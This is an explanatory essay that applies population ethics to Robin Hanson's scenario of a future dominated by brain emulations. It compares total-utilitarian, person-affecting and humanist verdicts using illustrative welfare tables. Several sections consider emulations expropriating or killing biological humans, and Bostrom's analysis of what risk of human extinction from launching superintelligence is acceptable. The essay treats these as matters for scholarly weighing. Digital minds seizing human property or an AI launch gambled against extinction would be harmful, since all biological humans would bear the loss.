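# How total-utilitarian, person-affecting and humanist values judge a future dominated by brain emulations

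## The emulation scenario and three ways of valuing it

A brain emulation, or em, is software that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built one yet. If people could build and run them cheaply, copies of a small number of people might do most of the world's work and outnumber biological humans many times over. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, described such a future in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, and in a 2026 talk with the same title as the book.

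People who accept Hanson's description still disagree about whether that future would be a triumph or a disaster. Much of the disagreement is ethical, over whose welfare counts and whether anything besides welfare counts. Most of the tools for this debate come from population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes containing different people or different numbers of people.

### What a brain emulation is

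*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives the definition usually used, in which a particular brain's structure is scanned in detail and used to build a software model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. The word comes from computing, where an emulator lets a new machine run an old machine's programs by imitating the old machine's low-level functions. A simulation need only match outward results, while an emulation also matches the internal causal steps that produce them, at some chosen level of detail. The paper also distinguishes three levels of success: a brain emulator models the states and dynamics of a brain, a mind emulation does so well enough to produce the experience that goes with a mind, and a person emulation reproduces one particular mind. Hanson's economic analysis depends only on how emulations behave,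 since employers pay for work. An ethical assessment also depends on whether they have experiences, and Hanson conceded in 1994 that some people would doubt whether an "upload", as he then called it, feels anything at all.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference between simulation and emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's style. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would recall the event or report having no memory of it.

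Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that people could copy a brain without understanding how it thinks, using only a database of its low-level parts and connections and the local rules by which those parts change state. In *The Age of Em*, a recorded talk about his book, Hanson compares the job to moving old software onto a new computer. He therefore assumes that ems are black boxes that people can switch on and off, copy, erase, and run fast or slow, but cannot edit.

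Researchers are a long way from emulating a person. They have basic models of nearly all the neurons in a worm and in a fruit fly, which has about 140,000, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to the synapse measures about a cubic millimetre, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells have been fully proofread. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) estimates that animals with fewer than a million neurons could be emulated within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most.

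### How copying drives down wages

Hanson's 1994 argument starts with an uploaded contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. Suppose she doesn't care whether more people like her exist, and she would keep her spouse, job and paintings while the copy started with nothing. Hanson reasons that she might agree if she thought the copy would be glad to exist, and that she might think so if its wages, plus interest on any initial wealth, covered some minimum standard of living. If wages were high enough, the copy could even start in debt for the price of its hardware, repay the loan and still find life worthwhile.

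It makes sense for an uploaded contract lawyer to copy herself whenever the new copy's wage would cover its running costs, including the loan, plus whatever margin she insists on. Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers their wage a little, and she keeps copying until the wage reaches the least she will accept. This happens even if most uploads refuse to take part, as long as a few are willing and cannot conspire to keep wages up. Pay in the trade falls to about the lowest wage any of them will accept, and by then a large share of all contract lawyers may be copies of one woman. Wages fall in the same way, but more slowly, in trades where no upload has experience, because an investor can lend a copy the cost of its training.

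Hanson expects em wages to fall close to subsistence, even though few people who would make productive uploads would work for that little today. As wages fall, only ems content with less would keep multiplying, and copies inherit their original's outlook far more reliably than children inherit their parents'. Lenders would speed up this selection by seeking out capable people with modest demands. The lowest wage ems accept would therefore fall towards the cost of running them. They would not be quite as poor as possible, because they would keep leisure that raises their long-run productivity enough to justify it, but they would lose other luxuries.

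Hanson gave a compact version of the result to Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans*. In symbols, the wage for a job falls to

w = h + T/n + e

where h is the cost of renting and running hardware for one em, T is the cost of training an em for the job, n is the number of trained copies, and e is whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the work. Training that costs a million dollars adds a million to what a lone em must earn, but only one dollar each when a million copies share it. What remains is mostly hardware. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson guessed in 2008 that the first such machine might cost many billions, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less.

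Machines have been replacing workers for centuries without making wages collapse, so Hanson has to explain why ems would be different. He argues that a machine usually takes over some tasks and makes related human tasks more valuable. Mass-produced cars, for example, raised the pay of car designers but ruined the livelihoods of stable hands. His formal model, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, includes both effects, so human wages first rise with the productivity of computers but can fall once computers do most jobs. An em, however, is an unusually close substitute for a person. Hanson said in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) that if ems are much better than humans at any jobs, they are probably better at nearly all of them, which leaves displaced workers few other jobs to move into. In *Brain emulation economies* (2015), he puts the tipping point at the stage when renting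 an em costs substantially less than a human needs to live on.

Total wealth rises throughout, because each added worker produces something and skilled labour is the scarcest input in a modern economy. But wealth per head falls, because the number of ems grows faster than the economy. If output rose tenfold while the number of workers rose a hundredfold, output per worker would fall to a tenth of its earlier level. Who gains then depends on who owns assets other than labour, such as land, hardware and shares in the firms that lend to uploads. Hanson argued in 1994 that an ordinary person with a fair spread of such assets could stop working and still grow richer, and that a government worried about the losers would do better to tax copies than to ban them.

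This scenario assumes that ems arrive while human-like labour is still worth buying. In 1994 Hanson argued that artificial intelligence designed from scratch might prove harder than copying a brain, and in his talk he estimated that it was two to four centuries away at the rate of progress veteran researchers had reported to him. That forecast now looks wrong. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a LessWrong memo, concludes that ems are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI for mental work. Hanson replies, in Overcoming Bias' *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, that plenty of tasks should remain for ems unless a single team invents a machine able to do everything, and that his scenario stays fairly relevant even if ems earn only a tenth of world income. The em world looks doubtful as a prediction, but we can still ask how good such a world would be if it came.

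### Who lives in the em world

Hanson defined the "age of em" for Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality* as the period that begins when ems are cheap enough to displace humans from almost all jobs and ends when the economy changes again into something else. All biological humans quickly retire. They start out owning all the capital, and since an em economy might double every month, they get rich very fast as a group. But Hanson warns that people who own little besides their ability to work will run out of money and starve if they have not arranged insurance or a share in the capital beforehand.

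Even rich humans are safe only while ems respect their property. Hanson expects that ems will, for much the same reason that workers today do not kill pensioners for their savings: robbing the retired would threaten institutions that everyone else relies on too. The analogy is optimistic, because affection and kinship also protect today's pensioners, and nobody knows how much protection would remain without them. A version of the em world in which the humans die therefore deserves consideration alongside the one in which they prosper.

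The em era lasts only a year or two of calendar time, so judging it alone leaves out nearly all of the future. A typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a biological brain and would experience the era as one or two thousand years. Hanson does not claim to know what follows, and he told his audience to worry about that more than about the safety of human retirees.

Very few people would have em descendants. In 1994 Hanson thought that copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all jobs. In 2016 he told MIT IDE that most ems would be copies of "the best few hundred humans", and Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* gives his range as a few hundred to perhaps a thousand. Even a thousand would be only one in eight million of the people now alive. Investors would choose people to copy for their productivity, so the typical em would be as exceptional as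 an Olympic gold medallist or a head of state, and probably a workaholic. Most ems at any moment would be "spurs", copies that last a few hours before they end or retire.

Hanson says he is describing this world, not advocating it. Near the end of his talk, he lists considerations for and against it and leaves his listeners to weigh them. The considerations in its favour are a vast population who find their lives worth living and are free of hunger and disease, and cities larger and more intricate than any today. Those against it are subsistence wages, short-lived copies, greater inequality, less democracy and perhaps less nature.

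### Three value systems

In population ethics, welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. A life with welfare above zero is worth living, and a life below zero is not. A life at zero is neutral, either because it contains nothing good or bad or because the good and bad cancel out.

A total utilitarian ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare. For N individuals with average welfare Q, the sum is N × Q. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023), in *Population Ethics*, compare a world of 100 people at welfare 10 with a world of 200 people at welfare 5. Both sums are 1,000, so the worlds are equally good on this view. It makes no difference whose welfare it is. Creating a new person at level 100 adds 100 to the sum, while lifting an existing person from level 1 to level 100 adds 99, so a total utilitarian has to prefer creating the new person, other things being equal.

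Many people balk at that. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up their intuition by saying that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". Person-affecting views try to make this intuition precise. They commonly rest on the principle that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Chappell and colleagues pair this with a second principle, that a person's welfare in a world where they exist is not comparable with their welfare in a world where they don't. Together, the two principles imply that adding a new life, however happy, does not improve the world. The simplest way to add up welfare on this view is to count only people alive when humanity makes the choice about emulation and anyone who will exist whatever it chooses.

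Counting only existing people has the ugly consequence that creating a life of unrelieved torment does not make things worse. Many who hold person-affecting views therefore adopt the asymmetry, which holds that creating a miserable life makes things worse but creating a happy one does not make them better. Their sum counts existing people in full and adds the welfare of other individuals only where it is negative, so each new individual with welfare w contributes min(w, 0). Chappell and colleagues, who reject person-affecting views, note that the asymmetry is intuitive to many but notoriously hard to justify from any deeper principle.

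A toy example shows how the sums differ. One person exists with welfare 10, and a choice would create two more people, one with welfare 8 and one with welfare −3.

| View | Whose welfare enters the sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian | Everyone's | 10 + 8 − 3 = 15 |
| Person-affecting, existing people only | Existing people's | 10 |
| Person-affecting, with the asymmetry | Existing people's, plus any negative welfare of others | 10 − 3 = 7 |

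Humanists, as the term is used here, value distinctively human goods such as love, humour, art and friendship, or the continuation of human beings, for their own sake. Scott Alexander expresses this view in his Slate Star Codex review of *The Age of Em*. He grants that a utilitarian would struggle to object to ems who are happy working eighteen hours a day because the economy selected for people who feel that way. But he replies that human values are complicated and extend beyond material security, and he asks whether someone who admits that these values are provincial and arbitrary can't still defend them.

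No agreed formula expresses this. Humanists care about several things that have no common unit, such as humour, friendship and the survival of the species. Adding up value may also be the wrong method. If what matters is that people somewhere continue to fall in love and tell jokes, one more joke adds almost nothing when there are already a trillion, but it would be terrible if joking ended altogether. Humanists also disagree about what to preserve. Hanson wrote in IEEE Spectrum that he expects ems to gossip, fall in love and make art, and a humanist who values those activities will want to know how much time an em's working day leaves for them. A humanist who values *Homo sapiens* will first ask whether any biological humans are left.

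### The fixed case

Using the same numbers throughout makes it easier to see how each change in moral values affects the judgment. The numbers are illustrative, not measurements or Hanson's forecasts.

| Outcome | Biological humans | Ems |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 8 billion at welfare 10 | None |
| Em world, humans as rich retirees | 8 billion at welfare 12 | 1 trillion at welfare 1 |
| Em world, humans dead | 8 billion at welfare 0 | 1 trillion at welfare 1 |

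A trillion ems means 125 for every human. This is a cautious estimate, since Slate Star Codex has the em population reaching the trillions within a few years. A welfare level of 1 means that em lives are poor and hard-working but still just worth living. Hanson might well put the figure higher, and some of his critics would put it below zero. A welfare level of 12 for the retirees reflects a modest gain from their new wealth, but applying it to all of them ignores the people without savings who would starve.

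The figures for humans cover life from the moment of choice onwards, so a person who dies at that moment scores 0. Earlier welfare is the same in all three rows and doesn't affect the comparison. Each em counts as one conscious individual and as someone new, not as the survival of the person whose brain was scanned. This is crude, because a spur that lasts an afternoon counts as much as an em with a century-long career. The first row is also crude, because it represents a future without ems but omits the later generations that such a future would contain. An existential catastrophe is an event that ends Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtails its potential for desirable development. Whether the em world is one depends on what the future without ems would have been like.

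## How total utilitarians add up an emulation future

A total utilitarian judges the fixed case by adding up everyone's welfare. Today's 8 billion people, at welfare 10, have a total of 80 billion units. In the em world with rich human retirees, the 8 billion humans, at welfare 12, have 96 billion units and the trillion ems have 1,000 billion. The total is 1,096 billion, nearly fourteen times today's. If the humans die, the ems' 1,000 billion units remain, which is still more than twelve times today's total. A total utilitarian therefore considers the em world a vast improvement either way, and the death of every biological human lowers its value by only about 9 percent.

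Total utilitarians add up lives this way because they think a life worth living is good for whoever lives it. If an em enjoys a friendship as much as a human does, it is hard to see why running on chips should make the em's enjoyment count for less. Anyone who prefers today's world therefore has to say that the good in a trillion worthwhile lives matters less than the good in 8 billion. That position is even harder to defend if the humans retire rich, because every existing person gains too.

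Em lives don't have to be very good for the em world to beat today's. Let q be the average welfare of an em. If the humans are dead, the em world has the higher total whenever 1,000q > 80, so q only has to exceed 0.08, less than a hundredth of what people have today. If the humans are retired, the condition is 96 + 1,000q > 80, so q only has to exceed −0.016. The average em's life could then be slightly worse than nothing, because the retirees' gain of 16 billion units would outweigh what the ems suffered. But if the average em had a welfare of −1, the total would be −904 billion with retirees and −1,000 billion without them. The case for approval therefore rests on em welfare being positive, which is an assumption of the fixed case.

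### How far Hanson is a total utilitarian

Hanson made a similar comparison on the web forum LessWrong, when a critic asked how his future compared with life now. Hanson objected that nobody gets to choose between the two, but said the em future "sounds good" because it would add trillions of worthwhile lives to the billions of human ones, which would happen anyway and be about as good.

A person can agree with that without being a total utilitarian, since nobody in Hanson's comparison loses anything. Someone might welcome new happy lives that harm nobody and still refuse to make any existing person worse off to create them. The version of the em world in which the humans die is a better test of whether someone is a total utilitarian. Hanson leans towards the totalist side in that case, since human extinction barely lowered the score out of ten that he gave the em future in an exchange on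 Econlib (2016). But he also described himself there as "an expert on facts, not on values".

Hanson is just as reserved in *The Age of Em*. In *Choices*, the chapter on whether the scenario is good or bad, he writes that the evaluation "depends, of course, on the criteria we use". He first considers the criteria most people apply when they talk about the distant future. He cites a 2013 study in which Bain and colleagues asked people to evaluate possible versions of 2050. People cared mostly about how warm, honest and friendly future people would be, and little about population or pleasure, which are the two things a total utilitarian multiplies together. Hanson suspects that people judge the far future this way partly to make a good impression, by showing respect for ordinary social norms. That may explain their answers, but it doesn't show that the total utilitarian's criteria are better.

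Elsewhere Hanson asks people to look closely at their descendants' lives before disowning them. *Superintelligence 18*, a post for a reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes him on a coming era with "far more creatures who consider their lives worth living" and better protection against extinction. If someone studies that era in detail and still rejects it, Hanson says, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong." A convinced total utilitarian could confidently say that person is wrong, at least if the era clearly had more total welfare than the alternatives.

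Hanson also argues on Overcoming Bias for "dealism", a theory of policy advice in which an adviser can reasonably aim to help clients get what they want and leave morality out. His colleague Bryan Caplan (2012) suspects that Hanson is a dealist for moral reasons, because he thinks it right to keep agreements and wrong to fight someone who offers a reasonable deal. Even if Caplan is correct, those are not total utilitarian principles. Hanson also writes on Overcoming Bias that he hopes the universe will fill with life. He grants that the quality of that life raises issues, but says he worries mostly about the difference between life and death. A total utilitarian would give quality as much weight as quantity, and would prefer a dead universe to one densely filled with misery.

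### Counting the lives that a ban would prevent

For a total utilitarian, the em era itself is a small part of the future's possible value. A trillion ems who each lived through two thousand subjective years would have about 20 trillion centuries of experience between them, but what comes afterwards could contain far more.

Bostrom made the best-known count in 2003. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10¹³ stars. He assumed that an advanced civilisation could build a planet-sized computer around each star and get 10⁴² operations per second from it. A human brain needs perhaps 10¹⁷ operations per second, and simulating enough of its surroundings adds little. The number of minds that could run at once is therefore

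10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

If a life lasts about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster prevents about 10³⁸ possible lives. Bostrom also made a more cautious estimate without digital minds. If each star supported 10 billion biological humans, the supercluster would hold 10²³ of them. The digital figure is 10¹⁵ (a million billion) times as large.

Humanity might instead ban digital minds permanently and still prosper, settling every star in the supercluster with people as well off as those in the fixed case. At welfare 10 each, these people would have 10²⁴ units per century. Digital minds would match that total with an average welfare of 10⁻¹⁴. A total utilitarian who accepts these estimates has to conclude that the ban would lose nearly all of the future's potential value, making it an existential catastrophe even though it killed no one and humanity flourished.

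Bostrom's figures estimate what matter and energy might support, not what anyone will build. They could be too high by several powers of ten and still count heavily against the ban, because a factor of 10¹⁵ is so large. But this assumes that the emulations' lives would be good. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that digital minds might make either an extremely positive or an extremely negative contribution to the value of the future, because they would be easy to copy and could differ greatly from any mind that evolved. A total utilitarian would see no loss in the ban if these minds had no experiences, and would rank it among the best decisions ever made if their lives were bad on average.

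A total utilitarian need not hurry, however. Galaxies last for billions of years, so delaying settlement by a few decades would waste only a tiny share of the future, while a disaster that prevented settlement would waste all of it. Bostrom calculated that lowering the risk of such a disaster by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. A total utilitarian could therefore support a long moratorium on ems if it improved the odds of a good outcome, but would oppose a permanent ban. By the same logic, an em era that never led to anything better could also be a disaster, depending on what other futures were possible.

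### Why the em world resembles the Repugnant Conclusion

The best-known objection to total utilitarianism comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In 1984 he pointed out that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, the total view ranks some much larger population higher, even though its members have lives barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. It follows from the formula N × Q, because a large enough population (N) makes up for any fall in average quality of life (Q) that leaves Q above zero.

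The em world looks like an economic mechanism for bringing this about. Copying continues until wages approach the cost of running an em, so the population grows as the typical income shrinks. In Fitch's interview with him, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson says that most ems "can barely afford to exist" while working hard for at least half their waking hours. In the fixed case, the population rises 126-fold, most of its members have a tenth of the welfare people have now, and once the humans die, nobody has a welfare above 1.

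An em on a subsistence wage could still, in principle, be very happy, whereas the lives in Parfit's larger population are barely worth living by definition. Bayesian Investor Blog's *Turning the Repugnant Conclusion into Utopia* (2009) suggests that poverty hurts because evolution shaped creatures to suffer when they have fewer resources than they evolved to use, and that a respectable civilisation would engineer that suffering away. It could then have a vast number of minds without lowering average welfare. This is a good reply for digital minds in general, but it doesn't help Hanson's ems much, because he assumes that nobody can edit them. The investors in his scenario could only select people who already bear poverty well.

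The em world with rich retirees also differs from Parfit's example in that the original population is still there and better off than before. This makes the em world easier to accept, but it also makes the Repugnant Conclusion harder to avoid. Huemer (2008) defended the conclusion with several arguments in *In Defence of Repugnance*. *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Population Ethics* (2026) restates one of them in three premises, which don't presuppose the total view and all apply to the fixed case.

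1. Making everyone better off and adding new people with worthwhile lives makes the world better. Start with today's 8 billion people at 10, raise them to 12 and add a trillion ems at 1. The em world with rich retirees is therefore better than today.
2. If two worlds have the same population, and one has a higher total, a higher average and more equality, that one is better. Give all 1,008 billion humans and ems a welfare of 1.1. The total rises from 1,096 billion to about 1,109 billion, the average rises slightly and the inequality disappears. This is therefore better than the em world with rich retirees.
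3. If one world is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. So 1,008 billion individuals at 1.1 are better than 8 billion people at 10.

Someone who approves of the first step because it makes nobody worse off is committed to approving of a world in which humans lose almost nine tenths of their welfare, unless they reject one of the premises. Each premise looks hard to deny on its own.

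The total view also has trouble with trades between groups. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" who gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose, so that a utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone to it. A single life that good is hard to picture, but *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* reports Parfit's observation that a large population can have the same effect. Ems as a group fit that description. In the fixed case, another 96 billion ems at welfare 1 would make up for all that the retirees lose by dying. If the retirees' land and savings could support more ems than that, a total utilitarian would have to rank the world without humans higher. Someone could accept that ranking and still forbid the killing that leads to it, but a plain utilitarian would forbid it only where doing so produces better results.

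### Views that reverse the verdict

Two views close to total utilitarianism avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by rejecting the first premise. On a critical-level view, a new life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some level α above zero. *Population Ethics* gives the value of a world on this view as N × (Q − α), and total utilitarianism is the special case in which α is zero. An average view ranks worlds by Q alone. Here is how the two compare with the total view in the fixed case, with a critical level of 2.

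| Outcome | Total | Total above a critical level of 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 80 billion | 64 billion | 10 |
| Em world, humans as rich retirees | 1,096 billion | −920 billion | 1.09 |
| Em world, humans dead | 1,000 billion | −1,016 billion | 0.99 |

Each em falls one unit short of the critical level, so a trillion of them subtract 1,000 billion. The retirees, at 10 units above it, add only 80 billion. A critical-level theorist who accepts these numbers must see the em world as a catastrophe, even though every individual in it has a life worth living. The em world becomes worse than today once the critical level, α, passes 1.016 if the humans are retired, or 0.92 if they are dead. Both thresholds are close to the ems' welfare of 1 because the ems are so numerous that almost nothing else affects the sum. If em welfare were 3 instead of 1, the em world would be far better than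 today at a critical level of 2.

The verdicts of critical-level views also depend heavily on how one counts short-lived copies. Suppose the same work and enjoyment could either fill one em's long career, with a welfare of 1,000, or be split among a thousand spurs with a welfare of 1 each. A total utilitarian is indifferent, because the sum is 1,000 in both cases. With a critical level of 2, the single career is worth 998 and the thousand spurs are worth −1,000. Since most of Hanson's ems at any moment are spurs, someone with this view needs to know whether a spur is a new individual or an episode in the life of the em it came from, which the formula doesn't specify.

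The average view's verdict depends on who is counted. If only the people living in each world count, average welfare falls from 10 to about 1.1, so the em world is worse. This view may lie behind many people's first reaction. When Hanson asked on Overcoming Bias why rich people are "so horrified by a vast future of poor folk", one reader suggested that they are closer to average than to total utilitarianism. Strictly speaking, though, the average should cover everyone who ever lives, including the dead. If 100 billion people lived before us with an average welfare of zero, the overall average would be about 0.74 in today's world and 0.99 in the em world with retirees, so the em world would be better. Oddly, then, how someone with an average view judges the future can depend on how badly medieval peasants lived.

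Some philosophers prefer a compromise in which each additional person matters less as the population grows. The value of a world is Q × f(N), where f rises ever more slowly towards a ceiling. On this view, the em world with retirees is better than today's world only if f(1,008 billion) is more than about 9.2 times f(8 billion). If f is already close to its ceiling at today's population, the result is much the same as on the average view.

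### How total utilitarians reply

Total utilitarians can answer that these alternatives have implications at least as bad as the one they avoid. With a critical level of 2, creating a trillion ems at welfare 1 makes the world worse by 1,000 billion. Creating 100 billion people at welfare −5, whose lives are not worth living, makes it worse by only 700 billion. On this view, someone forced to choose would have to create the miserable people. The average view has the same implication. Adding the trillion ems to today's population would lower the average to about 1.07, while adding 4 billion people at −5 would lower it only to 5. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion, and it seems to me worse than Parfit's.

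A critical range avoids both conclusions, but it leaves some worlds incomparable. Adding a life with a welfare between, say, 0 and 2 makes the world neither better nor worse, and one world is better than another only if it is better at every critical level in the range. The em world with retirees is much better than today's world at a critical level of 0 and much worse at 2, so neither can be ranked above the other.

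Gustaf Arrhenius and other philosophers have proved that no theory of population ethics can satisfy every principle that seems obviously right. Those principles usually include avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. The total view satisfies the others in these proofs, so total utilitarians think avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is the principle to give up. Huemer adds that opposition to the Repugnant Conclusion rests on intuition alone, and that several biases may distort this intuition. For instance, people are bad at grasping large numbers, and they may picture a life barely worth living as bad, though it is good by definition.

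The point about large numbers is weaker here than for Parfit's example. Total utilitarianism gives the same ranking at any scale, so we can divide the fixed case by a billion and compare eight people at welfare 10 with a thousand people at welfare 1. A thousand people are easy to imagine, so anyone who still prefers the eight has some other reason, although they may still be picturing the thousand lives as worse than they are.

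Rusonik and Gilboa (2025) give a more formal defence of adding up. They imagine a planner choosing between far-future populations before anyone in them has been conceived. They prove that if the planner's preferences meet three simple conditions, each position in life can be assigned a number so that the planner always prefers the population with the higher sum. The proof doesn't settle which positions should be assigned zero. An em with a welfare of 1 could be assigned 1, or it could be assigned −1 by subtracting a critical level of 2, which would turn a trillion such ems from a benefit into a loss.

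Total utilitarians can also deny that their view favours toil. *Thoughts on the Repugnant Conclusion*, a forum post, argues that the minds that produce a society's wealth need not be the minds whose lives make the society valuable. If machines without experiences could do the work, a total utilitarian would spend the proceeds on minds that enjoy themselves. This argument makes the total view more attractive but Hanson's em world less so, because nearly everyone in that world is a worker.

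Another objection is that utilitarians should not have started counting possible people. Crooked Timber's *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* holds that comparing populations in the abstract is a mistake, because real choices about population belong to families and political communities that already exist. Whether to allow ems is one of those choices, so the argument doesn't settle it, but it does change who has a say. According to Crooked Timber's *Utilitarianism* (2026), the classical utilitarians cared about the current population and the children who would actually be born, not about hypothetical extra people who might raise total happiness. The post attributes the change to Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian philosopher who argued that population should grow until total happiness, not average happiness, is as high as possible. On the older view, ems would matter once they existed, but their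 potential happiness would be no reason to create them.

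## How person-affecting views judge it by the fate of people already alive

Whether the 8 billion humans in the fixed case live or die makes little difference to a total utilitarian, but it is nearly all that matters to someone with a person-affecting view. If only existing people count, today's world has a total of 80 billion units of welfare, the em world with rich retirees has 96 billion, and the em world in which the humans die has 0. The trillion ems add nothing in either case, because nobody loses out if they never exist. The em world is therefore a fifth better than today if the humans become rich retirees, and a complete disaster if they die.

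### Which people count

Some people with person-affecting views also count everyone who will exist whatever humanity chooses, but here that adds almost nobody. An em economy would change where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, and a child conceived a month later is a different child. Pummer argues in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* that carbon policy would likewise change who exists by changing when and how people conceive. Within a few years, nearly every newborn would exist only because of humanity's choice. And if one possible outcome is that all humans die at once, there is no future child who exists in every outcome. The totals stay at 80, 96 and 0 billion.

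The asymmetry can make a bigger difference. It changes nothing if every em has a welfare of 1. But suppose each em has a welfare of −0.1, so that its life is slightly worse than no life at all. A trillion such lives subtract 100 billion units, which cancels out all of the retirees' welfare.

| Outcome (totals in billions) | Existing people only | With the asymmetry, ems at 1 | With the asymmetry, ems at −0.1 |
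|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Em world, humans as rich retirees | 96 | 96 | −4 |
| Em world, humans dead | 0 | 0 | −100 |

A total utilitarian would get the same figures in the last column, since both views count negative welfare in full. They disagree when some ems are happy and others are not. Suppose 1 percent of ems have a welfare of −2 and the rest are just far enough above 1 to keep the average at 1. The total utilitarian's figure for the world with retirees stays at 1,096 billion. With the asymmetry, the 10 billion miserable ems subtract 20 billion units and the happy ones add nothing, leaving a total of 76 billion, which is worse than today. Someone who accepts the asymmetry therefore needs to know how the worst-off ems live, not just the average welfare. Some defenders soften the view by letting happy new lives cancel out miserable ones, but they never let new lives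 as a group count for more than zero. That would bring the total back to 96 billion.

One way to justify the asymmetry is that a miserable em can complain about having been created, while nobody exists to complain when a happy em isn't created. Pummer notes that this explanation may contain its own asymmetry, because it counts possible complaints against an act but doesn't count possible gratitude in its favour. Many people find that difference compelling anyway.

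The verdict also depends on when it is made, because ems count as existing people once they exist. Banning them in advance would harm none of them, but switching them off a year later would kill a trillion people, and a person-affecting view would condemn the shutdown much as total utilitarianism does. If ems and humans came into conflict at that point, the ems' 1,000 billion units would outweigh the humans' 96 billion. Anyone who relies on a person-affecting view to protect biological humans therefore has to act before the ems are running.

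### The case for hurrying

Bostrom (2003) considered what follows if our obligations are mainly to people who exist or will exist. Extinction is then bad because it cuts lives short, by perhaps 40 years each on average. Bostrom called this a large disaster but put it in the same broad class as poverty, hunger and disease. On this view, preventing extinction is very important but doesn't automatically come before everything else.

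The calculation changes if some people alive today might live long enough to enjoy what an advanced civilisation could offer. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of that below 1 percent. He granted that extra money does little for people who are already rich, but future technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, whose value need not diminish in the same way. This gives people alive today a reason to hurry, since many of them will die within a few decades. A total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed, but someone with a person-affecting view has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people alive today will die of old age while waiting.

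In the fixed case, hurrying brings little benefit. Suppose an em economy would kill all humans with probability p and otherwise make them rich retirees. Someone who counts only existing people should accept the gamble if (1 − p) × 96 > 80, which means p must be below one in six. A total utilitarian who trusts the figures would accept it at any p.

A welfare of 12 represents more money, though, not more years. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, examines a gamble in which the prize is a much longer life. He compares launching superintelligence (AI that far surpasses human abilities) immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes that people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. With it, new medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07 percent a year.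 The average person would then live for another 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability p, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any p below about 97 percent. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. The limit is so high because the prize is 35 times as long as what people stand to lose, and it falls sharply if the prize is smaller. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these limits for different lengths and qualities of life after a successful launch:

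| Years left after success | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Waiting might make the launch safer, but people die in the meantime. At the start, about 2.5 percent of people die each year, so a year's delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by roughly that much. If research cuts the remaining risk by 10 percent a year, Bostrom's equations imply that people should launch once the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. Starting from a risk of 50 percent, that takes 9.4 years. When the risk is low, a further reduction of one percentage point justifies only about five months of delay, whereas a total utilitarian would wait more than ten million years for it.

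These results also depend on how much people value distant years. If they discount the future by 3 percent a year, the highest acceptable risk for launching immediately rather than never falls from 97 to about 44 percent. Bostrom also considers people who value each additional year less than the one before. He points out that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die on the spot.

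Bostrom doesn't apply his argument to ems. It doesn't require uploading, and he leaves digital minds with moral status for another occasion. But the inequality applies equally to any technology that might kill everyone or greatly extend their lives, and an em economy could conceivably do either. Its medical researchers might think a thousand times faster than ours, and existing people might live on as ems if uploading counts as survival. A retiree with 1,400 years left instead of 40, at today's quality of life, would have a welfare of 350 in the fixed case instead of 12. For existing people, the em world would then be worth a large risk, so the size of that risk matters a great deal.

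### Whether ems would leave the retirees alone

Hanson is optimistic mainly because he sees the retired humans as similar to pensioners, whom workers can't rob without threatening institutions the workers themselves need. In the passage Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson adds that workers have social ties to pensioners.

An obvious difference is that workers expect to grow old, while ems don't expect to become human. Hanson replies that ems will retire too, and will then be vulnerable in similar ways. An em who helped rob humans would weaken the rules that protect its own retirement. This argument works best if ems and humans depend on the same institutions. If ems could set up their own courts and banks, they could rob humans with less risk to their own savings. Social ties between ems and humans also look weak, since most ems would be copies of a few hundred people and most humans would have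 no close relative among them.

Caplan objects that the humans would have to survive a very large number of em generations. Because ems run so fast, even a small risk per generation adds up quickly. He supposes that each generation has a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity and concludes that the chance per human year is around 40 percent. That implies about 100 generations a year, since

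1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

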